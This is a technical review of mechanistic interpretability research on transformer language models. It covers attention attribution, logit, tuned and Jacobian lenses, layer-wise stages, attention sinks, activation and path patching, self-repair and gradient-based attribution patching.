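Kamath and colleagues use this to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another on a single prompt. Earlier graphs froze the attention patterns and added up all the heads on every route between two features, so they didn't show which heads mattered. To separate the heads without tracing an exponential number of paths, Kamath and colleagues extract features after every layer. Each link then spans one layer and cannot contain a chain of heads. The drawback is that links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for that prompt.

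### Aunt Sally

Claude Haiku 3.5 continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier attribution graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

QK attribution showed that that attention arose because the heads respond to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. The more specific response requires the "Sally" position to contain the information that an aunt has this name. Earlier heads had copied that information there from the first "Aunt". These earlier heads serve the same function as the previous-token head, but their attention scores came mainly from a match between "first name" at the query and "title before a name" at the key.

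Kamath and colleagues then tested the explanation by reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They did this only where the heads that contributed most, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to include so many heads because later ones compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

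When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", at least two independent matches between query and key features contribute to the attention from "Mary" to "Sue". "Mary" in the query matches "the token after Mary" in the key, which is ordinary induction. The features for names of aunts and uncles also match each other. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributed little to the score, which suggests that the two matches work independently.

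### Choosing B

Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The earlier graph again had only a direct link from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, and it left out the interesting part, which is why the heads attended to B rather than A or C.

On the key side, the explanation was a "correct answer" feature in the tokens of option B. This feature interacted with the constant bias in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. It also interacted with query features indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthened the tendency. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature at B and, in further runs, added it at A or at C. These edits changed the model's answer, which they took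 as support for the mechanism.

This leaves open how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. The graph suggested that features for 1945 combined with features for the end of the war, but the autoencoder failed to capture parts of the activations, so the details were unclear.

A simpler true-or-false question revealed more of the mechanism. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended strongly to "banana" when the colour fitted, and wrote features for plausible properties into the residual stream. Another group attended strongly to it when the colour did not fit, and wrote features for discordant statements. Later features for correct and false answers drew on these. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the colour first and then compare, but they found no clear sign of that. Replacing "yellow"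 with "red" in the queries of both groups of heads flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads also responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was correct.

### What the scores leave out

QK attribution explains a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the Paris example, the scores for "Paris", "is" and "in" were 4, 1 and 2, which gave "Paris" a weight of 0.844. If the score for "is" rose to 6, the weight on "Paris" would drop to 0.117, even though its own score and every feature pair behind it stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate attributions, including negative ones, for the competing tokens, but someone has to go through them by hand to see which mattered.

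The method also leaves out the effects of position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation affects the attention score, but the positional information is never in the residual stream, so no feature there can account for it. Kamath and colleagues ignored position in the Aunt Sally example, but they expect it to matter for induction. If a text has several names with titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title, and the feature pairs alone would not explain how.

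Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the autoencoder and its errors. They choose a property in advance and collect many queries, each with one key that matches it in that property and one that does not. They average the products of queries and keys separately for the matching and non-matching pairs, then subtract one average from the other. This cancels whatever the two groups have in common and leaves the directions in which the head compares the property. In a small trained head where they knew the right answer, the method recovered it when the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties apart. With too few dimensions, the properties overlapped and the method gave wrong counts.

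The researchers also tried the method on Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, using prompts that put nine objects in lettered boxes and asked where one of them was. Some heads found the box partly by the object's name and partly by its place in the list. Swapping the name and position components between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. However, the method requires a researcher to know which property to look for, and it left part of each score unexplained.

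### Recovering the routes from one run

Two other methods from 2026 trace composition back through the whole model using a single ordinary run. Both were tested on indirect object identification, a task in which a model should complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". In 2023, Wang and colleagues intervened in GPT-2 small to work out how it does this. The circuit they found involves all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the second "Bob" and feed the values of S-inhibition heads. These alter the queries of name-mover heads, which then copy "Alice" rather than "Bob".

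*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses both gaps in QK attribution. Its method, ACC++, splits the input to a head into signals. Each signal is the output of one earlier component along one direction that the head compares. ACC++ removes the most important signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It accounts for competing tokens by recalculating the softmax at every step, and for position by building the rotation into the vectors beforehand. Repeating this for each earlier head produces a graph. For Gemma-2 2B, the graphs for this task averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the previous version of the method.

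The graphs showed that one name-mover head in GPT-2 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. If the sentence starts with "Bob and Alice", four earlier heads mark "Alice" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that signal. If it starts with "Alice and Bob", this cue doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. By their statistical test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 were interpretable, but only 31 per cent in the larger Gemma. The method also does not trace what caused the output of MLPs.

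UNPACK, which Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) present in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, does continue through MLPs. It starts from the logit of the predicted token and passes credit backwards to the components that contributed to it. At each attention head, it splits the credit equally between the query, key and value routes and keeps a label for each. Chen and colleagues checked whether the routes agreed with the circuit from 2023. For each receiving head, they ranked all earlier heads outside the first layer by credit.

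| Receiving heads | Route | Earlier heads | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | query | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Name mover | key | S-inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| S-inhibition | value | duplicate detection | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | value | induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | key | previous token | 3 | 98% |

The second row is a control. The S-inhibition heads should act on the name movers' queries, not their keys, and UNPACK does rank them much lower on the key route.

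In a broader test on five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component affected later ones. They then cut each component's connections to later attention heads or MLPs and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and this worsening was between 0.72 and 0.96.

The table leaves out the first layer because its components received a lot of credit whether or not they were relevant to the task. When Chen and colleagues used similar sentences in which no name repeats, known-circuit heads in the layers soon after the first appeared on the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The first-layer components barely changed, as if they added the same constant to every prompt. A component can therefore contribute a lot to an output without determining which name the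 model chooses. Chen and colleagues could distinguish these two roles only by comparing matching sentences, which they didn't have for a second task, where the model must give a number greater than a given one.

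## How a prediction forms from layer to layer

ACC++ and UNPACK both start from a finished prediction and work backwards. Researchers can also inspect the residual stream at an intermediate layer using a lens, which translates the stream vector there into a ranked list of words from the vocabulary.

### Three lenses

The simplest is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final rescaling (norm) and unembedding matrix W directly to the stream vector h:

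logit lens(h) = W · norm(h)

This treats h as if the later layers had nothing to add, and it assumes that every layer uses the same direction for the same word. The second assumption is often roughly true, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions converge fairly steadily on the model's final prediction.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked much less well on other models of the time. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others. Its average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

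Their tuned lens adds a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = W · norm(A h + b)

The vector b compensates for what the later layers add on average, and A corrects for directions that change from layer to layer. Training adjusts both to match the lens's output to the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. The method assumes that a linear translation is good enough. It produced more accurate predictions than the logit lens with much less bias, and the directions it relied on most also tended to have a large effect on the model's output.

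Matching the final prediction has a drawback, however. A tuned lens can learn to guess the answer from clues in the stream before the model has worked it out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps for this reason. Their Jacobian lens measures causes instead of correlations. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it records how much each number in the final stream vector changes when each number in h changes slightly. The lens uses an average:

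J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = W · norm(J(l) h)

The change happens in layer l at position t, and its effect appears in the final layer at position t′, which can be later than t. The average therefore covers effects on later positions as well as later layers, and the lens ranks the words that a vector tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text. If J were the identity matrix, the lens would be the same as the logit lens.

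Gurnee and colleagues averaged the effect of a small change across 1,000 prompts to separate a concept's general tendency to come up in the output from its particular use in one text. This assumes that the average effect is a good guide to what a vector stands for on a new prompt. The lens also has only one direction per token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "spider", "eight" and "the", and the three numbers in the final vector are their logits. A middle layer represents "spider" as (0, 0, 2). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens reads this as "the". If the later layers on average turn this vector into (3, 0, 0), the Jacobian lens reads "spider". If "eight" usually follows in texts about spiders, the tuned lens may learn to turn the same vector into (0, 3, 0) and read "eight".

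*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers gave continuations such as "been" and "not", "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

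### One guess or several stages

There are two common accounts of what happens between the first layer and the last. In one, often called iterative inference, the model has a rough guess at the next token early on and each layer improves it a little. Belrose and colleagues took this view, and their tuned lens showed predictions that improved smoothly with depth. In the other, layers at different depths do different jobs, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones having finished theirs.

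If layers only refine a shared guess, removing one or changing their order should do little harm. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

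By contrast, deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but had much less effect in GPT-2. The refinement account fits the middle layers fairly well, but not the first layer, which does something no other layer can.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages, based on these tests and on measurements of what the layers do.

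| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join tokens into words and names | attention is more local; deletion does great damage |
| Feature engineering | build up features of the text | probes improve, but the predicted token hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | turn features into candidate tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | remove features and candidates that no longer help | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

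The promoting neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through. They seem to work as a group. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would end in "ing", and probes that used several neurons did better than any that used one. Working as a group would also explain why removing a single layer from the second half of the network does little harm.

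The stages are averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between them are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once. Some of the evidence for the stages depends on the logit lens, which showed little progress towards a prediction in the first half of the network. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. A jump in the logit lens's results in the middle of the network can therefore mean that the model has started to form a prediction, or only that the prediction has moved into directions that the unembedding can read.

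### Mixing, compression and refinement

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) ties the stages to attention sinks. It divides the depth of models with between 410 million and 120 billion parameters into three phases. In roughly the first 20 per cent of layers, attention is spread widely and mixes information between tokens. Then the vector at the first token suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, most heads direct their attention to it, making it a sink, and mixing largely stops. This phase lasts until about 85 per cent of the way through the layers. In the remaining layers, the vectors at other tokens grow to a similar length, and many heads attend sharply to their own position or the one before.

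The middle phase is called compression because the stream vectors, taken together, vary mainly along one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this with an entropy:

H = − sum over j of p(j) log p(j)

Here p(j) is direction j's share of the total squared length of all the vectors. If one direction has nearly all of it, H is close to zero. They proved that a very long vector at the first token guarantees this. Let c be that vector's squared length divided by the sum of the others' squared lengths. Even if the other vectors are all orthogonal to it, the largest share is at least c / (c + 1), so with c = 99 a single direction accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total.

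In a direct test of the cause in Llama 3 8B, removing what the first layer's MLP writes at the first token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and no sinks formed.

This is good evidence that sinks and low entropy have the same origin. It is weaker evidence that the model compresses the content of the text, because the entropy calculation includes the first token, whose enormous vector lowers the entropy even if all the other vectors keep their detail.

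On classification tasks, probes worked best on layers between 25 and 75 per cent of the way up the model and less well on later ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the logit lens to measure multiple-choice accuracy across layers, and found that it stayed roughly flat until 40 to 60 per cent of the way up, then rose sharply. So the middle layers hold information about the text in an accessible form before the model has turned it into an answer, although some of the late rise may again come from the lens.

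The two sets of stages only partly match. Lad and colleagues found the most local attention in early layers, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found broad attention in early layers and sharp local patterns in the final ones. Part of the difference may come from the measurements. Lad and colleagues measured attention to the previous five tokens, which falls in the middle layers if heads switch to a sink at the start of the text.

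The compression phase may also result from the standard transformer design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer showed the same three phases, while models with modified attention had milder compression and smaller sinks, and performed better.

### Whether models use all their layers

If the upper layers mostly refine a prediction, a deeper model may not be able to carry out longer chains of reasoning. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and also in Qwen 3.

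They first compared the length of what each layer adds with the length of the stream it adds to. This ratio normally declines somewhat because the stream grows as layers write to it, but here it dropped sharply near the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. The direction of the additions also changed near the middle, from tending to oppose what was already in the stream, which suggests that the earlier layers were erasing features, to tending to strengthen it.

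Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time while the model read primary-school maths problems, and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, but affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. In another run, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half now had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The upper layers therefore contribute to the next-token prediction largely independently of one another, and produce little that later tokens use.

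Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score should rise if harder problems need more steps through the layers, but it stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of a maths dataset and across questions that required different numbers of facts, with 20 examples of each kind.

They also tried to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, using a linear map for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers.

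Small models trained from scratch on maths behaved differently, using later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers as looped transformers do, and stronger still when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. On one test with longer calculations than in training, predicting only the answers during training raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36 to 63 per cent and a standard transformer's from 41 to 48. Transformers can evidently learn to use more depth for later steps, but ordinary training on text may do little to encourage this.

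Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated many of these measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer where the model switches from building features to refining a prediction. Larger models had more layers before this point, but the proportion of layers before it stayed fairly stable, including in versions trained to write out long reasoning. They concluded that those versions reason better because they write more, rather than because they compute more deeply at each token.

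The exact depth of the changeover depends heavily on how it is measured. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, Hu and colleagues found it 69 to 73 per cent of the way up when they looked for the switch from erasing to strengthening. They found it at 94 to 97 per cent when they looked for the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens began to overlap with the final ones. Both ranges cover everyday sentences, primary-school maths and competition problems, so difficulty made much less difference than the choice of measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

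The pattern also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 of them from seven families and found that a subset of layers often did most of the computation relevant to later tasks, while the rest mainly made small improvements.

But newer language models do perform some dependent steps in successive layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the Jacobian lens ranking, 21 reached the top about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. They confirmed that these depths mattered for the answer by replacing activations with ones from other runs, a method called activation patching. Csordás and colleagues could have missed a sequence like this, because a score averaged over whole layers can stay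 flat while particular results appear in order. Opus 4.5 may also differ from Llama and Qwen in how it uses its layers.

### A small set of concepts in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues argue more broadly that the middle layers of Claude models hold a small set of concepts that the model can report if asked and use in many kinds of reasoning. They call this a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience. Most other processing, including much of what it takes to write fluent text, happens outside it.

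They use the Jacobian lens to identify the set. At each layer, they approximate the stream vector with a sum of a few lens directions, typically no more than 25, and they call the set of all such sums the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject, the J-space part of the stream had meaningful content from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up the layers. Below that range the lens mostly gave noise, and above it the lens gave the token the model was about to write. Around 25 directions were active at a typical position, but together they explained at most 10 per cent of the variation in the stream.

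Gurnee and colleagues checked the lower boundary without the lens, because it could just be the depth at which the lens starts to work. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way up through the layers, they stayed close to those for one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to those for the other. The computation itself therefore seems to change at that depth, whether or not the lens captures all of it.

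The set also seems to have limited capacity. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens's top 25 at any one comma, however long the list became. But when all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. The model probably represented the category through many of its members.

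### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concepts the lens shows by swapping one for another and checking how the answer changed. Suppose the stream contains 3 units along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along "ant". The swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

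They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate fact (two-hop reasoning), and then tested whether the model uses the same direction for different tasks. If so, swapping France for China should change its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. They tried this with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
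|---|---|
| The intermediate concept, in Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same, in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5 | 70% each |
| One concept across 16 different questions | 76 of 192 |
| The same, at double strength | 101 of 192 |

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. If the concept swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

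Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. They derived a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, and split the vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The figure for the remainder fell to 6 per cent when they also held the concept's J-space part at its original value in all layers, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

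Other tasks hardly depended on these directions. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both tasks, so a correct readout doesn't show that the model is using the concept for its current task.

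Removing the ten strongest directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, had a similar effect. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

The results for numbers fit the theory least well. Swaps between number words often failed, and those words appeared only weakly in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside this set of concepts, or the directions for number tokens may not closely match how it represents them.

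### The review and the test on GPT-2

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer found strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and was most persuaded by experiments that changed hidden steps. In one, Claude had completed a couplet with "the coming fight". Swapping the planned word "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light" instead, so the word before the rhyme changed too.

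The reviewer was more cautious about the lens, calling it a crude approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that are not there. On this view, the lens is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. It shows which intermediate results a model has stored, but usually not how the model computed them.

The reviewer and two collaborators also reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts to fit the lens. The findings are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Claude. However, one of the controls was less clear on Qwen, because on some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. Those cases don't show that the model computed the two in sequence.

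An independent test on GPT-2 compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the remaining layer was almost a tie. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved its average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, possibly because the huge values at the first token had distorted the fit, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

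The Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the next token, so it can score badly on this test even when it reads a layer correctly. For example, it would score badly for reading "spider" in a middle layer that contains "spider" if the next token is "eight". GPT-2 is also a model on which the logit lens works unusually well. It is harder to explain why the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. According to the reviewer, including later positions accounts for most of its advantage over the logit lens in Anthropic's own comparisons, so it should have done better here.

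The test is therefore a good reason not to assume the lens works on small, old models. It doesn't contradict the swap experiments, because the tester didn't try to change any concepts in GPT-2, and a model with 124 or 355 million parameters may do little of the multi-step reasoning those experiments need.

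## Tracing cause and effect through the layers

A lens can show that "spider" is present in a middle layer, and an attention pattern can show where a head read from, but the model may not use that information to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation and see whether the output changes.

### Patching one activation at a time

Activation patching requires two similar prompts with different answers, such as "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher runs the model on "Rome is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "Paris is in" but overwrites one activation with the saved value. The later layers compute as normal, and the researcher measures how far the output has moved from "France" towards "Italy", conveniently as the logit for "France"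 minus the logit for "Italy". Repeating this for each component might give the following invented results.

| Activation copied from "Rome is in" | Logit difference | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0% |
| Early MLP at the first token | −2.0 | 75% |
| Early MLP at "is" | 4.0 | 0% |
| Later head at "in" | 0.0 | 50% |
| Another head at "in" | 3.6 | 5% |
| All of them | −4.0 | 100% |

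The shares for single components add up to more than 100 per cent because they overlap. The later head copies what the early MLP wrote, so patching either one interrupts the same route. The MLP has a larger effect than the head, so some of what it wrote must also reach the output by another route.

The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. Both prompts call for the name of a country, so a component that determines that the answer is a country will have about the same activation in each, and patching it will do almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that results apply only to the kind of prompt tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or how the prompt is altered could change the conclusions.

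The result also depends on which run receives the patch. The table shows noising, which puts activations from the other prompt into the "Paris" run to see what breaks the answer. Denoising puts activations from the "Paris" run into the "Rome" run to see what restores "France". If the answer needs two heads at once, as often happens when heads compose, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If the heads are redundant, so that either is enough by itself, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one doesn't break it.

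### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head can affect every component above it. Path patching sends the changed output to only one chosen receiver, while the others get the original. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, it preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

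They worked backwards from the output. Each patch replaced a head's output with its value on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, where no name repeats. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits showed that three heads, the name movers, pushed the output strongly towards the correct name, while two others pushed it away. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

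To learn why the name movers attend to "Mary", Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that mattered, the S-inhibition heads. Patching these made the name movers attend more to "John". They then worked backward from the S-inhibition heads in the same way and found the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

The full circuit has 26 heads. The heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' output from sentences that implied a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the four heads above. Patching in output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

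Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The circuit alone produced 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness. But if a model has two independent routes to an answer, a circuit containing only one of them can still be faithful. The researchers therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, to see whether the logit difference fell by the same amount in both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, most of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

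The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when the researchers disabled every MLP after the first layer.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the correct name. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

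McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit when they removed the layer. The drop was often smaller than the direct contribution, though it should be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. After the removal, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that normally push down the leading token pushed it down less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

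Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while models read ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

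Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the final rescaling, which divides the stream vector by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the vector counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head's contribution of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The logit falls by less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output.

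"Repair" may be a misleading word for much of the rest too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already opposing the removed one in the intact model, and that removing it merely releases this opposition. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each carried more than half of the judgement. The researchers set their signal to a strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component supported the correct answer:

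contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a component's own contribution is 1 logit and its slope with respect to the signal, γ, is −2. The component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is removed, so the 2-logit rise can look as if a backup has switched on. A backup that switched on at some point would produce a bend or a jump, not a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

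This is a better explanation than "other heads take over", but it rests on two tasks, and the researchers chose the 81 components for writing words related to truth or falsity. In the cases they checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the responses of known suppressing heads and other components separately in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Some of those components may also be reducing their opposition, since the study measured only how much their contributions changed.

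Removing one component at a time will miss some of the components that matter. GPT-2 small has eight documented backup heads for the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone. A backup head ranked above an ordinary head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This rose to 94 per cent when heads were ranked by how much more they mattered after the three name-mover heads had been removed.

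### Estimating the effects with a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests, which is too slow for a large model with billions of activations. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. If a component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on the other:

estimated effect = gradient at a × (a′ − a)

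According to *AtP* (2024), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between a and a′. Suppose the output is 4a − a², and patching changes a from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 4, but the gradient at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, twice the true effect.

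Errors of this kind were common in an early test. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching and found that they explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large.

Two corrections make the estimate more accurate. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between a and a′. In the example, the gradient falls steadily from 4 to 0, so its average is 2 and the estimate becomes the correct value, 4. The other correction adds a term for the curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that curvature causes most of the error and that one additional calculation is enough to estimate it.

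How accurate the uncorrected estimate is also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of real patching. For π0.5, directional changes to the instruction had the largest positive estimated effect of any change tested, but real patching showed that their effect was negative.

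### Building an attribution graph

Patching can show that an MLP matters without showing what it computes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with transcoders, which are wider networks that learn to produce an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes what the model has stored but not the calculation an MLP performs.

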